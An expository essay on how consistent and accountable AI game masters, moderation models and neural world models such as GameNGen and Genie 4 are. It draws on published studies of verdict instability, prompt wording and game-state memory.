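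Players mostly accepted this kind of steering, as they would in a short adventure with a human game master, but they cared about how it was done. The developers replayed three scenes with four ways of turning a player back, and nobody preferred a flat refusal. The most popular method showed the player what the action would lead to, sometimes in a vision, before returning to the planned story. This is more pleasant than a flat refusal, but it makes it harder for players to recognise that the action isn't allowed. If a guard can never accept a bribe because the plot needs the party to find the sewer, the game master should at least not let the guard keep taking the party's coins.

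### When bending a rule is good judgment

A good game master often violates Fuller's standards. If an unlucky roll would kill a new player's character in the first ten minutes, a kind game master may decide that the blow only knocked the character out. This breaks congruence, because the ruling doesn't match the written rule. But the group is playing to enjoy the evening, and following the rule would leave one player with nothing to do. A game master may also let the last goblins run away when everyone is tired of the fight, or let the guard take the bribe without a roll because the player's speech made the whole table laugh.

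Chen and colleagues left persuasion and intimidation out of their test because human game masters rule on them so differently. The bribe therefore has no single correct ruling. Even the case of the rough bricks is less clear-cut than the test treats it. At a real table, a game master might reply that the bricks are wet, or decide that the player has a point and lower the difficulty. The researchers could count the player's reason as irrelevant because they had fixed the facts of each scene in advance.

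Discretion differs from mere compliance in the reason for the exception. A game master who spares a beginner can explain the decision and would do the same for a beginner who had said nothing. A model that waives the roll only because the player phrased the action differently has no such reason. Charm can sway people too, and the study compared models with agreed answers, not with human game masters making rulings during a game, so humans might also have waived some of those rolls.

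A game master's discretion works at a table because the players can object at once. They heard the ruling and remember last week's session, so they can point out, for example, that the guard has already taken their money. The game master has to answer and can reverse the decision before anything else depends on it. If the game master handles objections badly too often, the players can find another one. The players are an informal version of Bovens's forum, with questions, judgment and consequences.

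A solo player can object to a language model's ruling too, but the model may accept the objection even when the player is wrong. This does little harm in a private game, because nobody else loses anything. Objections are more meaningful when code records the state of the game, because the program can then check a disputed fact, such as whether a guard has any coins.

### Thousands of strangers in one world

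In a shared world, favouring one player can harm another. Suppose a roll normally succeeds half the time. At the average rates in Chen and colleagues' test, a player who describes the action plainly would succeed about 52% of the time, because the model occasionally waives the roll. A player who always adds a plausible reason would succeed about 59% of the time, or 72% with GPT-5.4. If the prize is a rare sword that players can sell to each other, those who know how to talk to the model have an advantage. Players would soon share the best phrases, just as some of Habitat's residents exploited the price of crystal balls.

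Strangers also can't see the rulings other players get. At a table, everyone knows when a beginner gets a second chance and why. In a game with thousands of players, someone whose character died would learn from a forum post that another character had survived the same blow, and would reasonably suspect favouritism. The model may also rule differently on two identical bribes for no reason.

Corrections also become harder. By the time someone shows that the guard should not have opened the gate, the player may have sold the castle's treasure to people who knew nothing about the bribe. Taking it back would punish the buyers, but otherwise the player profits from the mistake. A human game master's knowledge of the players is the hardest to replace. A model could keep notes on who is new, bored or upset, but that would mean watching residents closely and treating them differently for reasons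 they can't see.

One possible compromise is based on the game in which Zhu and colleagues tested their assistant. All 71 participants shared one world, but they went on quests in groups of about three to six, usually with a human Dungeon Master, and then returned to a common hub. An operator could give a model wide discretion within a quest, where the people affected can object, and let code control what the group brings back. The model could then let the guard take any bribe, as long as the treasure behind the gate stayed within a limit that applied to everyone.

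## Do language models apply the same rule the same way?

A game master model may let one player bribe a castle guard but refuse another who typed the same words. The second player can fairly object, because a rule hardly functions as a rule if identical cases get different results. In Fuller's terms, the rule lacks congruence.

A model's verdict on the same facts can change when the operator runs it again, when someone rewords the case, when the operator switches to another model or a new version, or when the operator adds other rules to the list the model reads. Researchers have measured all four effects, mostly on legal questions and social media posts rather than in games.

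### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the software around it picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Above zero, the software sometimes picks a less likely token, so a second run can easily end in a different verdict. On most commercial services, answers to the same text can vary even at zero, when the software always picks the most likely token and the answer should be the same every time.

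The trouble starts because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model performs an enormous number of such sums for every token.

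The resulting differences are tiny, and they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model's next word could be either "know" or "have". In one run "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two answers continued from different words. The researchers ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The worst-affected model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across these combinations. Models that reason at length before answering were affected most, because an early difference has more text in which to grow.

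A server handles many requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on the batch's size, which changes the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main cause of varying answers, and rejects the common explanation that parts of the chip finish their work in an unpredictable order. A server that received an identical set of requests again would return identical answers. But users don't control what others send, so whether a player is banned could in principle depend on how many other players the server was judging at that moment.

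Engineers can largely remove this variation. Yuan and colleagues made their results almost perfectly reproducible by computing with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Thinking Machines Lab keeps the order of additions the same whatever the batch size. In a test, this produced the same answer every time but increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42, according to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

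### Five hundred hard cases, twenty times each

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested how often a model's verdict changes from run to run. They took 500 decisions by US federal appeals courts in which one of the three judges had dissented. They had a model condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed so that other models would not remember the outcome. Then they asked three leading models of the time which party should win, putting each question 20 times at temperature zero.

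Claude 3.5 gave each answer at least once on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, which did not allow a temperature of zero, did so on 14 of the 50 cases the researchers tried.

These were very hard cases, and the measure is strict because it treats a 19-to-1 split the same as a 10-to-10 split. Lopsided splits were especially common for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Even so, 20 runs will miss some instability. A model that gives its rarer answer 5% of the time has a 36% chance of never giving it in 20 runs.

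Each model was unstable on a mostly different set of cases. All three were unstable on only 24 of the 500, compared with the 11 or 12 expected by chance. An operator therefore can't reliably use one model to find the cases on which another is unstable.

A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently, for instance on whether a limit on commercial speech went further than necessary. The quality of the analysis doesn't help a resident who receives one of these answers, because an explanation for the opposite verdict would have looked just as sound.

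### What a majority vote can and can't fix

Suppose that a moderation model convicts in 70% of runs on a certain set of facts. Two players whose cases have those facts will get different verdicts if the model convicts one and acquits the other:

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

So the model treats identical cases differently 42% of the time. The operator could instead run the model five times per player and follow the majority. The chance that at least three of five independent runs convict is:

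10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.837

The 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four of the five runs convict. The chance of different verdicts falls to 2 × 0.837 × 0.163, or about 27%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Runs that convict | Different verdicts, one run each | Different verdicts, majority of five | Chance that the majority convicts |
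|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 48% | 43% | 68% |
| 70% | 42% | 27% | 84% |
| 80% | 32% | 11% | 94% |
| 90% | 18% | 2% | 99% |

Voting does little in the closest cases, where it is most needed. Reducing the 70% case to about 5% would take 21 runs. Voting also reinforces the model's tendency whether it is right or wrong, so if the player in that case is innocent, the chance of a wrongful conviction rises from 70% to 84%.

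An operator more worried about punishing the innocent could require all five runs to convict, much as Valve once required its jurors to be nearly certain. That would cut the chance of conviction to 17%, but two identical cases would still get different verdicts 28% of the time.

The calculation also holds only if the runs are independent. Five runs at temperature zero on a lightly loaded server may repeat one answer, so the operator would have to raise the temperature, which could change the 70% figure.

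A better use for the extra runs is to find close votes, which the operator could send to a person while the model handles the rest. If the model convicts in 70% of runs, a set of five runs splits three to two about 44% of the time. At a 95% conviction rate, that happens only about 2% of the time.

### The same facts in other words

Two players rarely describe the same event identically. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested how much wording matters, using 138 invented insurance disputes that depended on the ordinary meaning of a term. In one, an artist fills an upstairs bath with paint to dip her sculptures in, and the bath cracks and leaks. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". The researchers phrased the question of whether she was covered in nine ways and put each version to 15 models. For example, one version asked "yes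 or no", another asked "no or yes", and another asked whether the model disagreed that she was not covered.

The verdict stayed the same across all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 disputes. The wording of the questions partly explains this. Double negatives confuse people too, and four of the wordings accounted for 67% of the answers that went against a model's own majority. But even without those four, the answers were unanimous only a third of the time.

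Most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, and the test took their first word as the verdict, so they had no chance to reason before answering. GPT-4, one of the strongest, gave the same verdict in every wording on only five disputes, but did so in at least eight wordings on 68. Current models would probably do better, but Chen and colleagues' test of dice-roll rulings showed that they are still sensitive to wording.

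Purushothama and colleagues worry about "prompt shopping", in which someone with a stake in the result rewords the question until they get the answer they want. In chat moderation, this is mainly a temptation for the operator, who writes the question, but in a game the player writes much of the question and may be tempted too.

The study also gives a reason not to treat consistency as a goal in itself. Three of the smaller models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question, which made them consistent but uninformative. The researchers had roughly 30 human judgments on each dispute for comparison. In the case of the leaking paint, GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the artist, but only 17% of the human judgments did.

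### A new version of an equally good model

Replacing a model with one of equal accuracy can change many individual decisions. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, before instruction-following models became common in moderation. They trained a classifier for toxic speech 40 times on the same data and changed only the random seed, which sets some of the model's starting numbers and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published reference model. At least two of the 35 disagreed on 34% of the test statements. In a second model family, with 16 versions, the figure was 24%.

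Both figures would rise if more versions were compared, so they overstate how many verdicts change when one version replaces another. On average, two versions from the first family disagreed on 8.3% of statements, and two from the second disagreed on 6.9%. At those rates, an update would reverse about one verdict in 12 or 14 on these deliberately difficult test sets, even though overall accuracy hardly changed.

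In the second family, versions gave conflicting answers on racist statements more than twice as often as on sexist ones. The models also tended to disagree on statements that had divided human annotators, but some of the conflicts were over statements on which every annotator had agreed.

Larger language models also differ from each other. On the 500 appeals cases, pairs of models gave the same answer 70% to 79% of the time. Replacing Gemini 1.5 with GPT-4o would have changed about 28% of the answers, although some of that is ordinary variation between runs.

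### A rule alone and a rule among others

A moderation model often reads a whole code of conduct at once, and each rule can affect how it interprets the others. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, using 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour. Six models judged 500 exchanges between users and AI systems, first against one rule at a time and then against the full list. The researchers repeated every judgment five times.

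In one exchange, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The AI system replied that it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it read only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it read all 57 rules.

Depending on the model, 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules showed a statistically significant shift, and nearly all the shifts were towards leniency. Many of the largest shifts were on rules about style, such as being warm. But the models also became more lenient about staying within an agreed scope and trying to prevent imminent harm, which are among the specification's most important rules.

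These percentages count rules, not verdicts, so a rule can shift significantly while most verdicts on it stay the same. Liao and colleagues also counted how often the verdict on a whole list contradicted the separate readings. This rose from 10–30% of exchanges with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of the rise may come from errors adding up over more readings. If a model wrongly found a violation in 1% of its separate readings, 57 readings would contain at least one false alarm 44% of the time. The rule-by-rule shifts are better evidence because errors don't add up in them this way.

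The stricter reading is also not clearly the right one, since lawyers interpret a provision in light of the text around it, and a sensible moderator does the same. Liao and colleagues object that the model does this silently, without any stated order of priority. An operator who added 20 rules about trading and usernames could weaken the rule against threats without changing its wording, and neither the operator nor the residents would have any reason to suspect it.

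### The contrary evidence from Bluesky

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) obtained much steadier results in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* They collected posts from the social network Bluesky and asked models to moderate them under four sets of instructions. The shortest set only briefly defined each kind of violation, and the longest was a full policy of about 3,000 words. For 95% of random posts, Gemma 4 made the same decision about whether to flag the post under all four sets. Qwen 3.5 did so for 96%.

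This is good evidence that a long policy does not confuse a model. But most posts on a social network are plainly harmless, and a model that never flagged anything would score 100%. Human annotators considered only 27 of the 1,000 random posts unsafe, fewer than the 40 or 50 (4–5%) that changed status.

Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the models' flagging rate, a shift toward leniency that also agrees with Liao and colleagues' findings. Here the leniency was an improvement because it brought the models closer to the annotators. The detailed policy included exceptions that the models couldn't apply without reading them, such as one for crude language that expresses exasperation without attacking anyone. Some of the leniency that Liao and colleagues found may also be good judgment.

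The headline figures from these studies look contradictory mainly because they count different things:

| Study | What changed | Cases | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | Nothing | Appeals that divided the judges | Cases with both answers in 20 runs | 10.6–50.4% |
| Purushothama and colleagues | Wording of the question | Insurance disputes | Unanimous verdicts across nine wordings | 0.4% |
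| Gomez and colleagues | Random seed in training | Difficult toxic and harmless statements | Statements on which any two versions disagree | 24–34% |
| Liao and colleagues | Surrounding rules | Exchanges with AI systems | Rules with a significant shift | 64.9–78.9% |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Detail of the instructions | Random social media posts | Posts with an unchanged decision | 95–96% |

An operator would see something like the Bluesky figure across all its traffic and something closer to the appeals figure among disputed cases, which include most of the cases residents appeal.

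### Are human judges any steadier?

Gomez and colleagues compare a model whose verdict depends on a random seed to a judge who flips a coin. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recount a real case in which James Shull, a Virginia judge, settled a child custody dispute with a coin toss, and the state's Supreme Court removed him from the bench. For Gomez and colleagues, even a correct verdict is unfair if chance produced it, and the person it affects can't tell it apart from a reasoned one.

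People are inconsistent too, as the same studies partly show. The judges had split two to one on all 500 appeals, so two judges picked at random from one of those panels would disagree two-thirds of the time. Any two models disagreed on at most 30% of the cases. The comparison is unfair to the judges, because the researchers chose cases on which judges had disagreed. But the split decisions show that trained people with the full record in front of them can reach opposite conclusions.

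Two of the researchers independently labelled each Bluesky post. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If that figure describes the choice between safe and unsafe, they agreed on roughly 92% of posts. But many of those posts were easy. When two researchers judged whether Gemma 4 or Qwen 3.5 had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed, kappa fell to 0.27.

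Every court and every moderation team would therefore fail a test of perfect consistency. But that doesn't excuse every inconsistency in the models. The human figures describe disagreement between people, whereas the appeals test found models disagreeing with themselves. None of these studies put the same question to one judge 20 times, and a judge would remember the earlier answers. Human disagreement also doesn't explain why equally accurate classifiers conflicted over statements on which all the annotators had agreed.

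Courts also make their disagreements visible. A dissenting judge writes an opinion, and the losing side may be able to appeal to different judges. A model returns one confident ruling, with no sign that another run might have produced the opposite one.

Players can exploit a model's variation more easily than a person's. Suppose a game master model lets a guard accept an absurd bribe in 30% of runs. A player who can keep trying will get past the guard within five attempts 83% of the time. A human game master would notice the repeated request.

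An operator could fairly compare its model with its moderators by giving the model and several moderators the same disputed cases, then giving them the cases again some weeks later. The rule-of-law argument would favour using the model if its rulings were more consistent than the moderators', but if they were less consistent, the operator would have little justification for letting it issue permanent bans alone.

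### Fixed versions, precedents and training

Using one fixed version of a model prevents verdicts from shifting when the supplier releases an update. It doesn't prevent variation between runs, which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found even though they used fixed versions throughout. If the operator also removes the effects of rounding and batching, the same text will always get the same verdict, so an auditor can check a disputed verdict by rerunning the case.

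Determinism is useful for checking, but it does not guarantee equal treatment. Two players' cases are almost never worded identically, and a trivial difference in wording can still change the verdict in a close case. Determinism also hides how close a case was, because the software returns the same verdict every time, whether it had 51% support or 99%. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference altogether, though it accepts that it is technically possible with trade-offs.

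Courts make their decisions more consistent by following precedents, and Majumdar and colleagues tried something similar with language models. Instead of detailed rules, they gave the models ten past Bluesky decisions for each kind of violation. When those decisions were the most typical examples, the best model did about as well as it did with the full written policy, but cost nearly three times as much to run. It scored 0.59 with the examples and 0.60 with the policy on a measure that combines precision and recall.

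Choosing the precedents most similar to the case at hand, as a lawyer would, was the worst method in this experiment. Across ten models, the false-positive rate on random posts was 28.7% with similar examples and 13.6% with typical ones. The researchers suspect that the models matched superficial features, such as a rude word, without considering what the post meant.

The choice of precedents may be partly responsible. The similar violations were all posts that Bluesky had labelled, while the safe examples came from verified organisations such as news media and universities. The models therefore saw plenty of rude posts that had broken the rules and probably very few that had stayed just within them. Precedents might work much better if they included similar posts that had been judged acceptable, but this experiment did not test that.

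One of three remedies Liao and colleagues tried for the problem of long rule lists was to make a model give a verdict on each rule before its overall verdict. This made three models more consistent and two less so. Training worked better. When they rewarded Gemma 4 for verdicts on the full list that agreed with its separate readings, contradictions fell from 70.9% of exchanges to 37.5%. But this trained the model to match its own earlier readings, including any mistakes in them. The researchers point out that they could equally have trained the separate readings to match the verdict on the full list, so somebody has to decide which reading the model should follow.

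Their third remedy was to have Gemma 4 rewrite the rules and search for cases that the new version still left unclear. The two best revisions stated which rules take priority and which have exemptions. These revisions removed the contradiction in 17.8% and 21.4% of test exchanges and introduced one in only 4.0%. The gains were smaller than those from training, and the test used a single judge model. For a virtual world, though, rewriting the rules is more attractive than training, because residents can read and dispute a stated priority but can't inspect what training did to a model.

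### When one steady answer is the problem

A model could apply a rule consistently and still do harm if the rule had more than one reasonable meaning. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model settles on a single meaning and so bypasses the discussion through which people would normally work one out. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing each book.

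People and institutions also often settle what ambiguous terms mean. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models differ from them because one model answers so many people, users tend to take its answer as final, and it usually lacks the procedures people use to contest an official interpretation. A model's interpretation can also become entrenched when developers use its outputs as training labels, as Roblox did when it trained its voice classifier on labels produced by other software. If many worlds rely on similar models, a resident who dislikes one world's definition of harassment may find the same definition in the others.

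Habitat's residents were evenly divided over whether murder was a crime or part of the fun. If a perfectly consistent administrator had given them all the same answer on the first day, they might never have held the debate that led them to elect a sheriff.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful. A player appealing a ban needs a decision, and there is little to debate about whether using an aimbot is cheating. Their worry matters more for terms like "harassment" or "rude", whose meaning a community may still be working out. For such terms, the operator could let the model answer "unsure", as Liao and colleagues did, and have people decide those cases.

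Questions that divide people are hard to find by asking one model repeatedly, because it can give the same answer every time. Comparing different models may reveal more. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 each rarely changed their decisions, but Gemma labeled some posts rude that Qwen labeled harmless. Two researchers who reviewed these disagreements agreed on the better decision in only 40% of them.

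## Genie 4 and game worlds generated by a neural network

Anti-cheat systems, speech filters and game master models work inside worlds run by ordinary code. Since 2024, neural networks called world models have also begun to run game worlds. A prominent example is Google DeepMind's Genie 4, which some paying subscribers have been able to use since November 2026.

### One door, two loops

Many times a second, an ordinary game reads the player's input, applies written rules to the game state and draws the result. When a player presses the key to open a door, the code checks that the player is close enough and that the door is unlocked, then changes the door's entry in the game state from "closed" to "open". The next pictures show the door sliding aside. If the player leaves and comes back ten minutes later, the code reads the entry again and draws an open door.

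*From Pixels to States* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a player of the action game Black Myth: Wukong presses the attack key, the game's code first checks the player's stamina, whether the attack is available again, and whether the opponent's position and current movement leave it vulnerable. The code then decides whether the attack hits or misses and only afterward draws the result, so the image plays no part in the decision.

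A world model in its simplest form predicts the next picture using only the last few seconds of pictures and player inputs. When the player presses a key that opened doors in its training data, it draws the door sliding open, but it keeps no record of the door's state. Once the player walks away, the door soon drops out of the recent pictures. When the player returns, the model draws whatever usually stands in a place like this, which could be an open door, a closed one or a blank wall.

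### Doom without its code

The first convincing demonstration used Doom, a shooter from 1993. Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), a team mostly from Google, presented it in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*. They trained a program to play Doom and recorded its sessions from its first random key presses onwards, so the recordings covered both clumsy and skilled play. They then retrained Stable Diffusion, a network that makes pictures from text, on 70 million examples from the recordings. The resulting network, GameNGen, produces the next picture from the last 64 pictures and key presses.

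GameNGen starts each picture as random noise and cleans it up in four steps. On one of Google's AI chips, each step takes 10 milliseconds and converting the result into a full picture takes another 10, so it generates 20 pictures a second. Its own pictures become part of its input, so small flaws could accumulate. In an early version, picture quality collapsed within about a second. The team fixed this by corrupting the past pictures during training, which taught the network to correct flaws in them.

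Ten people compared short clips of GameNGen with clips of the real game. They picked out the real one 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% with 3.2-second clips (guessing would give 50%). With three-second clips recorded after five to ten minutes of play, they did no better than guessing. These results are impressive as a test of appearance but are weak evidence about memory, because a three-second clip can't show whether a monster killed two minutes earlier is still dead. The researchers, who knew the system's weaknesses, could often identify the real game within a few seconds.

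GameNGen's 64 pictures cover just over three seconds, yet parts of the game state last for minutes. Doom shows the player's health and ammunition at the bottom of the screen, and the network copies these numbers from one picture to the next. It infers other facts from clues. Low ammunition, for example, suggests that the player has already fought the monsters in the area. But if a player keeps shooting, GameNGen may produce an enemy that wasn't there, because the program it learned from usually fired when enemies were present.

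In a separate test, the team varied the network's memory from one to 64 past pictures. The version with 64 predicted the next picture only slightly better than the version with four. One likely reason is that very few pictures depend on something that happened long ago. A network trained to predict the next picture gains almost nothing from remembering a door it will rarely have to draw again.

The survey *World Models* (2026) stresses GameNGen's achievement in learning to count ammunition and move enemies without anyone giving it a rule for either. The lack of explicit rules also makes such a world difficult to govern.

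### How long a fact survives

A simple calculation shows why memory is so demanding. Suppose a network carries a fact, such as "this door is open", correctly from one picture to the next with a probability of 0.9999. At 20 pictures a second, a minute takes 1,200 pictures. If errors are independent, the chance that the fact survives the minute is:

0.9999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.89

| Time | Pictures | One fact survives | Ten facts all survive |
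|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,200 | 89% | 30% |
| 2 minutes | 2,400 | 79% | 9% |
| 10 minutes | 12,000 | 30% | less than 0.001% |
| 1 hour | 72,000 | 0.07% | practically never |

To keep one fact for an hour with 99% reliability, the network could make an error in no more than about one in seven million pictures. An ordinary game doesn't have this problem, because an entry in its state stays the same until some code changes it.

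Real errors are not independent. While the door is in view, each picture of it helps the network draw the next one correctly, so the fact is much more likely to last than the table suggests. Once the door leaves the network's memory, the fact may be lost immediately. The calculation is more realistic in treating an error as permanent, because after the network has mistakenly drawn the door closed, that picture becomes its best evidence about the door.

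### From Oasis to Genie 4

Oasis, a Minecraft imitation that the companies Decart and Etched released in 2024, made the problem easy to see. Willison (2024), a programmer who tried it, noted that whenever a player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, the model replaced the surroundings with new ones. A picture of plain sky contains almost no information about the landscape below it.

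DeepMind's Genie systems are designed to generate many kinds of worlds rather than copy one game. Genie 2, from December 2024, could turn any image into an explorable world. It could run for up to 60 seconds in theory but often went wrong much sooner, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*. Genie 3 produced sharper pictures and let users trigger events.

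DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes it as a real-time simulation with its own sound, more advanced physics and natural human movement, steered by Google's Gemini models. A user starts with a text description or an image, then explores the scene and can type to change the weather, move the camera or add a character, and characters can speak.

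A language model called Gemini 3.8 Flash steers events in Genie 4 like a game master, a level above the physics. Gangwar (2026) explains in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds* that when a user asks for a complicated event, the model divides it into smaller steps. It monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, checks that the steps are on track, and revises them if the user asks for something else.

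Google first gave access only to testers it had chosen. On 18 November, it began opening Genie 4 to eligible subscribers of its AI Ultra plan, as Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available*. DeepMind also lists Genie 4 on Google's services for developers, so other companies can start building on it.

Reports differ on how long a Genie world lasts, but all the figures are well short of a normal evening's play. Gangwar writes that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. But Engadget reported that DeepMind said Genie 3 could manage several minutes, and Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, lists only "around a minute of continuous interaction". The figures may measure different things, such as how long a scene stays consistent and how long a user may stay in it.

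On the same page, DeepMind admits that objects and visual details can drift, especially in longer sessions, after several complicated changes, or when the user moves around a lot. Readable text often appears only if the user included it in the original description. DeepMind also says that interaction among several users and independent characters in a shared environment is an unsolved research problem. This last limit matters most here because disputes between residents can arise only in a world that has more than one.

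### Looking away and looking back

Viewers soon found drift in DeepMind's own demonstration videos, and *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collected several examples. A second castle appeared as the camera moved, and a tower changed from square to round within about 11 seconds. In another scene, a motorcyclist acquired a helmet, although the published description said he wore none. This change is significant because it contradicted one of the scene's few written rules. These are casual observations of a few clips, so they don't show how often such changes occur.

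The best systematic evidence comes from models other than Genie. For *WorldProbe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested ten publicly available world models. They had an AI agent steer the camera through more than 1,600 sessions of up to three minutes, adjusting its route to what each model generated. When the camera left a place and came back the same way, the models sometimes kept the place's rough shape but lost the surface detail. When it came back from a new direction, they often generated an entirely different scene. Objects also split, vanished or multiplied during the sessions.

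Newer models generally deteriorated more slowly. Another AI model rated the content of single pictures on a ten-point scale. Ratings for the steadiest of the ten world models fell by about one point a minute, while those for the least steady fell six times as fast. The models' typical performance is probably worse, because the ratings cover only sessions that passed a basic quality check, which 10% to 51% of attempts failed, depending on the model.

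One remedy is to store old pictures and retrieve them when the player returns. This works well for a landscape, but a game world is supposed to change. In an example from Li and colleagues, a skill demolishes a building, which will be standing again if the model retrieves an earlier picture. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a model that merely replays old views can pass a memory test even when the scene should have changed. Such a model might show the door closed after the player had opened it and still get a perfect score for consistency.

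### Writing the state down again

*From Pixels to States* argues that generated worlds need a game state between the player's action and the picture, as ordinary games have. Some outcomes depend on facts that no picture shows. For example, whether a blow kills an opponent depends on how much health the opponent has left. A network can learn to keep such facts in internal numbers, but people can't read those numbers, and they are unreliable when a visible change has an invisible cause.

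A written state can be read and checked, but it is harder to train on because ordinary gameplay videos don't record each character's health. Li and colleagues therefore recorded more than 90 hours of fights in Black Myth: Wukong, along with the game's internal state for each frame. They concede that a list of separate facts only partly captures continuous movement.

*PlayGen2* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), another simulation of Doom, keeps a written record of the game's state and splits the work between two networks. The first maintains a three-dimensional grid showing which spaces are solid, and a table of the player, monsters, projectiles and items with their positions, sizes and speeds. After each action, it predicts how these will change. The second network turns the result into pictures, which never feed back into the state, so an error in drawing a corridor can't change the corridor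 stored in the grid. A monster near the player keeps moving when the player looks away and can attack from behind. More distant monsters stay in the table but do not move.

In ten-minute trials, PlayGen2 kept its picture quality fairly stable, while an older system that worked from pictures alone had deteriorated badly after five minutes. Recording the game's state did not make the physics reliable, because a network still predicts how the state changes and no code stops the player from entering a wall. Between 5% and 7% of encounters with obstacles, including landings, left the player deep inside something solid. The rate was about the same on new maps as on the training map, so the network had learned something general about walls.

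PlayGen2's table covers creatures, projectiles and items, and its grid treats the rest of the map as fixed, so neither has an obvious way to represent a door that opens.

Other systems also leave the rules to code and use a neural network only for the pictures. *State World Models* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which an AI agent writes a small program for each world. Every rule in the program has a condition and an effect. For example, a chest opens only if the player has a key. The program fixes these rules before play begins. When the player tries to open the chest, the program determines the outcome, and a video model receives instructions to show it.

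The researchers tested this idea with 50 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair started from the same picture and the same action, but a hidden fact, such as whether the player had the key, required different endings. A pair counted as correct only if both clips showed the right ending. They tested eleven video models with the rules alone, and the best got 16 of the 50 pairs right, or 32%. If each case had two possible endings, random guessing would get 25% of pairs right on average.

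When the researchers told one of these models, MiniMax-H3, exactly which ending to show, it succeeded in 32 pairs, but the forbidden ending also appeared in the clips for 30 of them. With the complete system, which also gave the model a rough 3D preview of the scene, it succeeded in 46 pairs, and the forbidden ending appeared in only one of them. The pairs tested single actions, so they don't show how errors would build up over a long game. The system also generates one clip per turn instead of responding continuously.

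*WorldRuler* (2026) adds a way to save a world's rules together with the objects they govern. An operator that reloads a world where a door has been opened, for example, also gets back the rule that allowed it to open. This would be useful in a dispute, because the operator could otherwise judge an event by rules that changed after it happened.

The four designs give different answers to who controls the door:

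| Design | Where the door's condition is kept | What decides whether it opens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | Written state | Code | The original Doom |
| Pictures only | Recent pictures | A network | GameNGen |
| Written state, learned physics | Written state | A network | PlayGen2 |
| Written state and rules, generated pictures | Written state | Code | *State World Models* |

Genie 4 is hard to classify because, as Popular AI notes, too little is public about its internal workings to rule out some representation of space underlying the pictures it generates.

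### A law that nobody wrote

Suppose two residents of a shared generated world race across the rooftops for a prize. Both jump the same gap, but one lands and the other falls. In an ordinary game, the operator could look up the maximum jump length and each runner's position. In a world with learned physics, the network predicted a landing for one runner and a fall for the other. The loser may have started from a slightly worse position, which fair physics would take into account. Or the predictions may have differed by chance, or one may have been wrong because the training data showed few people jumping from that kind of roof.

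Fuller's requirement of congruence can't be applied here, because nobody has announced a rule about jumping and nobody could find one by reading the network. Neither the loser nor the operator can therefore show whether the fall was an error. GameNGen can, in principle, be checked against the original Doom. Shooting does not create monsters under Doom's code, so a monster that appears this way in GameNGen is a bug. A world that Genie 4 generates from a paragraph of text has no original to compare it with.

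Gemini's steering makes it even harder to find the cause of an event. If a bridge collapses under a resident, the physics network may have predicted that such a bridge would break, or Gemini may have caused the collapse as a step towards an event that somebody requested. DeepMind's content safeguards could also influence what happens. The resident would see the same collapse in every case. Ordinary game masters steer events too, but their players know who is responsible.

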